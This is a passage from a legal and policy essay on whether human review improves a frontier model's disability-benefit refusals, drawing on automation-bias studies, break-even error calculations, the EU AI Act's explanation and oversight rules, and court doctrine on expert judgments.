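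Deployers do not always meet this standard. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how, in recruitment, a manager may weigh a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with one click because of a low automated score.

The guidance sets no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer can't take account of pages she hasn't read. At one minute a page, the claimant's file would take 10 hours. If 10,000 claimants a year asked for a review, the department would need about 60 full-time doctors to do the 100,000 hours of reading.

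Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports a past ICO warning that a system can be so hard to interpret that nobody, however diligent, can meaningfully review its output, which makes the decision solely automated. A frontier model may well be such a system. But a reviewer who meets all these requirements could still make the department's decisions less accurate, because the requirements cover her powers, training and method but not how often she is right.

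### The break-even error rate

Whether review improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, s the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Review corrects a share e·s of all appealed cases and introduces new errors in a share (1−e)·f. It therefore improves accuracy only if

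$$e \cdot s > (1-e) \cdot f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad e > \frac{f}{s+f}$$

As an illustration, suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 10% of correct decisions. The break-even error rate is then 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. In 1,000 appealed cases, review would have these effects:

| Error rate before review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Change in number of errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
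| 2% | 12 | 98 | +86 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | +65 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | −40 |

The ICO advises deployers to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system. In the first row, reviewers reverse 110 decisions, or 11%, and 98 of those reversals are mistakes. A manager who saw only the 11% might blame an accurate system for the reviewers' mistakes.

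The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is doubtful for disability benefits. A wrong refusal can leave a sick person without an income, while a wrong award costs the department money. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad, review is worthwhile when 5·e·s exceeds (1−e)·f, and the break-even rate falls to about 3%. Someone could therefore want review even while accepting that it makes the department less accurate overall.

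Now suppose a department doctor ignores the model's output and decides each appealed case afresh, with a 12% chance of error whatever the right answer is. She catches 88% of the model's errors and wrongly reverses 12% of its correct decisions, so her review breaks even when 12% of the refusals are wrong, the same as her own error rate. If only 5% are wrong, she fixes 44 errors per 1,000 cases and creates 114. This estimate may be too favourable to her, because it assumes that cases that are difficult for the model are no harder for her than other cases.

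### Experiments with people and machines

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads reviewers to accept more wrong outputs, while overconfidence in their own judgment leads them to reject more right ones. Researchers have found both problems among trained professionals.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

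*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a chest X-ray study from the same year, found the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, and treated the two as more independent than they were. Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI system is usually better than combining them.

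Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The standardised effect was −0.23, usually considered small. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. For example, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%.

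The hotel review study is closer to the claimant's situation because the system was more accurate than the people checking it. People still did much better with the system than without it, so a department that compared only assisted and unassisted doctors would conclude that the combination worked. It would have to test the system alone to discover that the doctors were reducing its accuracy.

Those experiments predate mid-2023, and most of the systems were much weaker than current models. Later trials gave doctors access to general language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted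 physicians.

Training does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all received 20 hours of instruction in using AI. One group saw correct advice from a language model, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

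Everett and colleagues got better results with a more structured process in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). They had 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT assess cases separately, then gave the clinicians a summary of where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians was not statistically significant.

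Companies have since replaced the models in these trials with better ones, which makes the reviewer's job harder. If only 1% of appealed decisions were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those errors, they would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 correct decisions to correct more errors than they introduced.

These trials are imperfect evidence about review, because most tested people who received advice before deciding, whereas appeals start with a completed decision and often bring new facts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a situation closer to review, in which American bail judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they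 made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveys 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues from earlier evidence that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the task and that their proposed form of oversight works.

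### Reasons to keep a human reviewer

Reviewers may know facts that are missing from the system's data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk model to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, probably because they had other information about the families.

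A benefits reviewer can also ask questions. If one report says the claimant walks a mile every day and another says she can't climb stairs, a short conversation might reveal that the first report is three years old. The fourth Uber driver's interview mattered in court as evidence of human involvement, but an interview can also produce evidence for overruling the system. The reviewer needn't weigh the new fact by herself, though. She could add a note of the conversation to the file and run the model again, since a frontier model can read it.

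Other questions have no independently correct answer, such as whether the department should use a discretion the law might give it to waive a deadline for someone who was in hospital, or to make an exception for severe hardship. The break-even formula doesn't apply here because nobody can measure e, s or f. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Binns defends human involvement as a way to provide individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits instead of generalising from others. But a model can also produce a thoughtful argument for mercy. The stronger reason to leave such choices to an official is that she can answer for them to the claimant and the public, though different officials may treat similar claimants differently.

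Wrongly refused claimants also tend to appeal more often than others, because people who know they qualify have more reason to appeal than people who suspect they don't. Suppose the model refuses 80,000 claims and 4,000 of those refusals, or 5%, are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, but only 10% of the others, the department receives 1,600 justified appeals and 7,600 unjustified ones. The error rate among appealed refusals is then about 17%. With the earlier values for s and f, reviewers would fix 960 errors and create 760, so review would reduce the total number of errors.

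But if 20% of the correctly refused claimants appeal, the error rate among appealed decisions drops to about 10%, and the same reviewers do more harm than good. Whether review works therefore partly depends on how well the department explains its decisions. A letter that helps people recognise a real mistake raises that error rate, but people who receive a vague letter have to guess whether there was a mistake.

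American health insurance shows how strong this selection can be and how many people it may miss. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns About Service and Payment Denials*, a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, found that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of denials, and that insurers overturned 75% of those. A reversal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong, and these were not decisions by frontier models. Still, a department can't conclude that its other refusals were correct just because nobody challenged them.

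### Better review procedures

One common proposal is for the reviewer to form her own opinion before seeing the model's output. This should make her less likely to copy its mistakes, but it may also make her cling to her own. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, both s and f would rise. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between having the reviewer answer first and showing the output first.

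The ICO recommended in 2019 that deployers train reviewers to be sceptical of the system, tell them how often it might be wrong, and assure them that nobody will penalise them for overriding it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The assurance matters because a reviewer who fears for her job won't reverse anything. But when the system is very accurate, scepticism without a particular sign of error will mostly lead to new mistakes.

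The department could instead limit the reviewer to checking the inputs and rules. She would check that every page belongs to the claimant, that nothing is missing and that the model had this year's rules. If she found a mistake, she would correct it and run the model again. Suppose such a review catches 20% of errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of correct decisions. The break-even error rate would be about 2.4%. At a 5% error rate, the review would fix 10 errors per 1,000 cases and create about 5, whereas the broader review in the table would fix 30 and create 95.

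This procedure would leave 40 of the 50 errors in place, including most of the model's medical misjudgments. It might also be unlawful if the department barred the reviewer from changing the outcome on medical grounds, because the ICO expects her to have discretion over the decision. The department could let her keep that power but advise her to use it only when she has a specific reason to doubt the model's medical judgment.

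Disagreement with a second model could provide such a reason. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 claims, each misjudges 50, and 30 of those errors are the same. The models disagree on 40 claims, and the first model is wrong on 20 of them. If reviewers re-examine only those 40 claims and perform as they did in the earlier illustration, they fix 12 errors and create 2. They might do worse in practice, because cases where the models disagree are likely to be hard for people too.

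The second model cannot reveal the 30 errors both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The department therefore cannot treat agreement between two leading models as proof that a refusal was right, or as grounds to deny a claimant the review she is entitled to.

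The department should measure s and f whatever procedure it chooses. It could do this by mixing cases that the specialist panels have already decided into the reviewers' ordinary work, including some where the model was wrong. This would also help identify reviewers who approve everything. With a very accurate model, a careful doctor and a careless one may both agree with it 97% of the time, but the careful one should catch more of the model's errors in the planted cases.

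### The reviewer in the claimant's case

A reviewer should probably start with the claimant's file rather than the diagnosis. If she finds another patient's scan in the file, she can remove it and run the model again, even though she may be worse than the model at diagnosing lung disease. She can also call the claimant about any contradictory reports and obtain a missing letter from a specialist. If the law allows a hardship exception, she can decide whether to grant one and explain why.

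The reviewer can contribute much less if the file is complete and the only question is how the claimant's three illnesses combine. Her view that the claimant seems unable to work is some evidence, but the model is usually more accurate. She would have a better reason to intervene if repeated runs or a second model gave a different answer, or if the model's stated reasons contradicted the records. She could then refer the medical question to the specialists, whose judgment is more reliable than hers. Without any such sign, she should usually let the refusal stand if she cares only about accuracy, even when she would have decided the claim differently.

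## The EU AI Act's explanation right and human oversight duty

If a department doctor properly considers the claimant's file before refusing her claim, the GDPR may no longer entitle her to an explanation of the model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. It is mainly a product safety law for companies that develop AI systems (providers) and organizations that use them (deployers), with the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. But Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call this the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it fairly late, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained anything like it.

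### Who can ask, and about what

Under the Act's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if it made a decision about her on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view of the harm seems to be enough, without proof.

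The system must also be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for deciding on public benefits, scoring credit applicants, pricing life and health insurance, hiring and dismissing workers, admitting students, policing, and handling asylum claims. The benefit claimant and the Uber drivers would be covered, but someone whose car insurer used AI to set her premium would not. Article 86 excludes one item on the list, safety components of critical infrastructure.

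| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including some scores on which others rely | Also decisions that a person makes on the basis of the output |
| Uses covered | Any, if the system processes personal data | Only those listed in Annex III |
| What the deployer must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
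| Right to human review | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | No |

It is unclear how much a decision must depend on the AI system's output for Article 86 to apply. Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on the output, which might exclude a doctor who reviewed the file carefully and then agreed with the model. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader test, which requires only that this kind of use can substantially influence the result. They point out that the SCHUFA ruling had already extended the GDPR to many decisions that people make using a score. Article 86 would add almost nothing if it covered only those decisions, and they assume that lawmakers meant it to add something. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

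Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that don't materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the explanation right as excluding a system that was exempt when its provider supplied it. But the deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used the system only for something minor, because it could then avoid the duty at will.

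Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, since people can't ask about a system they don't know exists. This duty covers more decisions than Article 86 does, because any assistance counts. If a deployer doesn't disclose this, Wendehorst and Dorffner would expect it to give some account of how it reached the decision when there are objective signs that it used such a system, such as widespread use in its industry.

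### What the deployer must explain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The department can do this truthfully without understanding the model's internal workings. It can say that the model read all 600 pages and recommended a refusal, and that a doctor saw the recommendation before looking at the records herself.

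The deployer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken", which refers to the decision rather than the system's output. If the doctor formed her own view, the main elements are presumably her reasons, and the department can state them even if nobody knows why the model recommended a refusal. That makes Article 86 easier to satisfy than the GDPR duty, which concerns the procedure and principles by which the system used the person's data. But if the doctor signed after two minutes, she has no reasons of her own to report, and the department must explain the model. Under Recital 171, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a letter that only listed "medical evidence" would probably be inadequate.

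### Human oversight of a superior system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A model that is more accurate than its overseers affects each of these abilities differently.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A department doctor can learn from the specialist panels that the model is wrong about 5 claims in 100, and perhaps that it does worse on rare illnesses. She can also notice when it has skipped half a file. Medical misjudgments are much harder for her to recognise, because some correct outputs will look odd to her and some mistakes will look ordinary.

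They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The doctor can know about it, but the trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that knowing about it doesn't eliminate it. Relying on the output of a superior system is also usually the right thing to do. She needs to know when not to rely on it, and she can't learn that from a general warning.

The most doubtful requirement is that overseers can correctly interpret the output. If the model gives a claim a score of 0.8, and the panels find that about 80 in 100 claimants with that score qualify, the doctor can interpret the score to that extent, but she doesn't know why this claimant got it. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, so a provider could argue that it need only supply the best existing tools, even if they reveal little. On a stricter reading, a provider may not sell a system for a listed use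 if no available tool lets people interpret its output correctly.

The doctor can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system, however capable it is, provided she has the authority and nobody punishes her for using it. She does not need to understand the system to do any of these. But if she overrides the model without a specific sign of error, she will usually be wrong. A department that decides 200,000 claims a year handles about 800 each working day, so stopping the model would soon create a long queue unless enough doctors were ready to take over. Stopping it would hardly be practical for a department that had dismissed most of its doctors.

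Article 14 therefore guarantees control better than it guarantees good judgment.

### The deployer's duties and the two-person rule

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a serious enough risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Where they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Another patient's scan is not relevant to the claimant's case, so she could argue that the department breached this duty without knowing anything about the model herself.

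Article 14(5) of the Act sets an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, though a false match in these areas could do some of the most harm.

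Suppose each checker independently catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Two checkers would let through 16% of the false matches (0.4 × 0.4) but block 19% of the true ones. For a watchlist this may be acceptable, because a blocked match means the police leave someone alone. In practice the checkers are unlikely to be fully independent, since the system picks out people who look alike and both checkers see the same two pictures.

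The same rule would work less well for benefits. Assuming 5% of refusals were wrong, two doctors with these error rates who both had to confirm every refusal would correct 42 errors per 1,000 refusals and create about 180 new ones. One doctor would correct 30 and create 95.

### General models and the supply chain

A frontier model becomes part of a high-risk system when a provider builds a product on it to assess benefit claims, not merely because someone could use it that way. Suppose a software company builds a claims tool on another firm's model and sells the tool to the department. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system, the department is the deployer, and the model's developer is a supplier. But if the department itself uses an off-the-shelf general assistant to decide claims, Article 25 makes the department the provider, because it has changed the system's intended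 purpose. The department then has the duties of both provider and deployer.

The regulation that amended the Act in 2026 strengthened the duties to share information. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assistant's original provider must give the new provider documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to exempt it, which would leave the department responsible for a system it could not properly examine.

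If a supplier's model is part of a high-risk product, the supplier and the product's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines.

Each party in this chain holds part of the information needed for an explanation. The department has the claimant's file and knows what its doctor did. The software company knows what instructions its tool gives the model and how the tool performed in tests. Only the model's developer can examine the network's internal activity or, with many closed models, read the full chain of thought. The claimant can demand an explanation only from the department. The software company owes the department instructions for using the tool and interpreting its outputs, and the developer owes the software company whatever their agreement specifies. These duties concern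 how the system works in general. None clearly requires the developer to help explain a single refusal, so a careful department would include that requirement in its contract.

### The amended timetable

The amending regulation was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86.

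The delay covers only part of the Act. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the general starting date, 2 August 2026, still applies to provisions without a date of their own. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable does not mention it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed part. A deployer can argue that no system listed in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which has no later start date of its own, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too.

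Even if she won that argument, Article 111(2) would probably defeat her. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This limit covers Article 86 but not the bans in Article 5. Every high-risk system in use today falls into this group, and none can have met the condition yet because the start date is in 2027. She might reply that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that writing an explanation requires no redesign, but the wording is against her. Under the most likely reading of the adopted text, Article 86 formally applies but gives her nothing she can enforce yet.

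She might have to wait well beyond 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank that keeps an old system unchanged has no final deadline. Frontier models may lose the exemption sooner, because deployers replace them often and a new model would probably count as a significant change. Until the exemption ends, she has to rely on the GDPR. The notice duty in Article 26(11) is also postponed.

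### Standards and guidelines for oversight

The recitals in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the oversight duties. The law firm Cobalt reports that the Commission has published separate guidelines on the transparency obligations in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

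The most important feature of an oversight standard is whether it measures results. A standard that required providers to test overseers on cases with known answers would reveal when a doctor makes a superior system's results worse, whereas one that required only a warning about automation bias, a stop button and a training course would not. Lawmakers have relaxed the Act's general rule on staff training. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 will still require competent overseers when it starts to apply.

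### The objection that the right misleads people

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) criticises the explanation rights in the AI Act and the GDPR as "reassuring but ultimately misleading". A legal explanation is supposed to give the cause of a decision and its justification, but most machine learning systems draw statistical inferences and can't meaningfully provide either. Counterfactuals don't solve this problem. On this view, explanations can help auditors but are too weak to be the legal basis for holding deployers to account.

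Dirutigliano and Baldini identify a similar problem in their 2025 article *The Right to Explanation*, which has the same title as Vredenburgh's. They cite a finding that owning a dog correlates with lower creditworthiness. If a lender truthfully told an applicant that her dog counted against her, she would learn of a correlation but not why she should be refused the loan. Dirutigliano and Baldini still want a right to explanation to be a pillar of regulation, because people without one are even less able to contest a decision.

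The objection is convincing when a deployer presents a model's output as if it were an official's reasoning. It has less force against the duty to explain the system's role, because that role is a matter of office procedure. If the department had to admit that its doctor spent two minutes on the file and had never overruled the model, the admission would be good evidence that the decision was in substance solely automated. That could bring the claimant's case back under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though it wouldn't tell her why the model recommended a refusal.

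## How courts have treated expert judgments that laypeople cannot follow

Long before AI systems made decisions, judges had to rule on expert judgments they could not check. Few judges could have worked out whether buried nuclear waste will leak or whether a sample contains a suspect's DNA, but courts found ways to accept or reject such judgments without redoing the science. A court could use the same methods to review the decision to refuse the benefit claimant, but those methods partly rely on facts about human experts that may not hold for a frontier model.

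### Deference and the hard look

American courts often defer to an agency's experts, and a leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that no radioactive material would escape from a future underground repository for the country's waste. An appeals court found this arbitrary because the assumption kept uncertainty about leaks from affecting decisions on individual plants. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

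The justices still asked whether the Commission had considered the relevant factors and stated a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The Commission had published the main uncertainties. Its staff had estimated, for example, that a meteor large enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. The Commission had also assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the store, to offset any optimism about what happened later. A judge can follow this reasoning without being able to calculate how often meteors strike.

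Eighteen days later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the same Court ruled against an agency that had dropped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency dropped the rule partly because it doubted that people would keep the belts fastened, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see this omission without any engineering expertise. Lawyers call this closer scrutiny hard-look review, because judges check whether the agency took a hard look at the problem.

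Judges have disagreed about how much science they should learn to review expert decisions. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers challenged an order to reduce the lead in petrol because the agency hadn't proved that lead from cars caused actual harm. This was hard to prove because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood carries no sign of its source. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result, but warned that judges without technical training are dangerously unreliable reviewers of scientific evidence. He wanted them to insist on procedures that expose the evidence to criticism. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that judges must acquire whatever technical background they need. He preferred no judicial review to a charade in which courts approve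 what they have not understood.

The Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach in 1978, when it held in *Vermont Yankee* that courts generally can't impose more procedure on agencies than the statutes require. Bazelon also wrote the opinion that the Court reversed in *Baltimore Gas*.

A judge who shared Bazelon's view would ask whether the benefits department had tested its model, published the error rates and let the claimant answer the evidence. One who agreed with Leventhal would also learn enough statistics to recognise a bad test. The scientists who wrote the studies in *Ethyl* could explain them, but even the model's developer doesn't know why it refused the claim, so neither judge could find out by studying.

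The department may also not deserve so much deference. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact", and whether the claimant can climb a flight of stairs seems closer to the latter. The Commission's optimistic assumption was one figure in a deliberately cautious table, whereas nothing offsets a mistake in a single refusal.

Until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts also deferred to agencies on questions of law, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although lawmakers can still give an agency discretion. The ruling left deferential review of factual findings and policy choices in place. An American court could therefore decide what "unable to work" means in law and still defer to the department on whether the claimant's lungs leave her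 unable to work.

### The Munich microscope

European courts also allow some discretion in technical judgments, but they demand more care in return. The Technical University of Munich asked to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission refused on the ground that a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. It relied on a group of experts, and told the Court of Justice that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information.

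In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to make complex technical evaluations. According to the summary on the legal database Lexploria, this freedom makes procedural rights fundamentally important. These rights require the Commission to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned make her views known, and give adequate reasons.

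The Commission had failed on each point. Nothing showed that the experts knew the chemistry, biology and geography relevant to the university's research, or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to comment on their opinion, and the Commission's stated reasons were inadequate. The Court declared the refusal invalid without deciding which microscope was better.

A department that always adopts its model's output is in much the same position as the Commission. Under this ruling, it should at least have to show that the model is competent to judge claims like this one, and that the claimant could respond to the evidence before the refusal. It could show both without being able to explain the network. The duty to give reasons is harder to meet, because of the problems that arose in CK's case.

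### Testing the method instead of the result

Courts face a similar problem when a party calls an expert witness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the conclusion. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A judge can answer these questions without knowing whether the drug is harmful.

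Software makes it harder to separate a sound method from a faulty application of it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting through mixed DNA samples. The program estimates how much more probable a mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. Its developer argued that the method was well validated, that the source code was secret, and that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

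The appeals court nevertheless ordered the prosecution to give Pickett's experts access to the code under a confidentiality order. Even if the theory was sound, the people who wrote the program could have made mistakes in implementing it. The judges noted that outside reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs. They also gave less weight to validation studies that the developer's staff had helped write.

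Reading the code wouldn't help the benefit claimant much, because the medical judgment depends on the network's weights, and an expert can't search those for a faulty line. But the principle that a party may test the system independently still applies, so her experts would need permission to run the model on cases they choose.

Experts who rely on AI already have to show that their methods are reliable, but a party might avoid that test by having a technician print out the result. A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would apply the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) would ordinarily require the party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

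Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the system to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

The department could probably prove a low average error rate. Suppose its specialist panels examined 2,000 claimants and found the model wrong about 100 of them. The true error rate would very likely be between 4% and 6%. But under the draft note, a court would also consider whether the tests resemble the case at hand. If only ten of those claimants had this claimant's three illnesses, and the model was wrong about one, its error rate for people like her could be from under 1% to over 40%. A court that admitted the output because of the average would therefore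 know very little about how accurate the model is for people like her.

Rule 707 may never take effect. The advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish the first draft in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without a human expert. Law professor Andrea Roth replied that existing rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

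The technology experts the committee consulted on 15 October had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is closer to adopting rules. Its proposal would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and their prompts (Legal 500, *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon*, 2026).

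### Professional opinion and unexplained verdicts

English courts have often judged doctors by the opinions of other doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither restrained him nor given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it, and Bolam lost the case.

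The House of Lords added a check in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), which concerned a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties whom a doctor failed to attend. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The Lords held that a court need not accept a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis. The court has to be satisfied that the experts weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and the boy's family also lost.

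These tests are poorly suited to a system that outperforms doctors. A court applying them decides whether a doctor was at fault, but a refusal that many careful doctors would support can still be wrong. The system might also be right for a reason that no body of medical opinion has yet accepted, and it would then fail the *Bolam* test because it was better than the doctors.

Some legal decisions come without reasons. A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a government minister by answering 32 questions about eight defendants with only yes or no. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, but it held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict with the help of the indictment, the judge's directions and precise questions to the jury. The court found Taxquet's trial unfair because only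 four questions concerned him, they were too vague to show which evidence had persuaded the jury, and he could not appeal on the facts.

The department could likewise ask the model precise questions, such as how far the claimant can walk, how long she can sit and how often her symptoms stop her from concentrating, instead of asking whether she qualifies. If an official then applied the legal test to those answers, the letter could truthfully say that she lost because the model estimated that she could walk 400 metres. She could dispute that figure without knowing how the model arrived at it. The department would have to check that splitting up the question didn't make the decisions less accurate.

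A jury has another source of authority that the department can't copy. People accept its verdict partly because the defendant's fellow citizens gave it, not because they think twelve laypeople are especially accurate.

### Two rulings on secret scores

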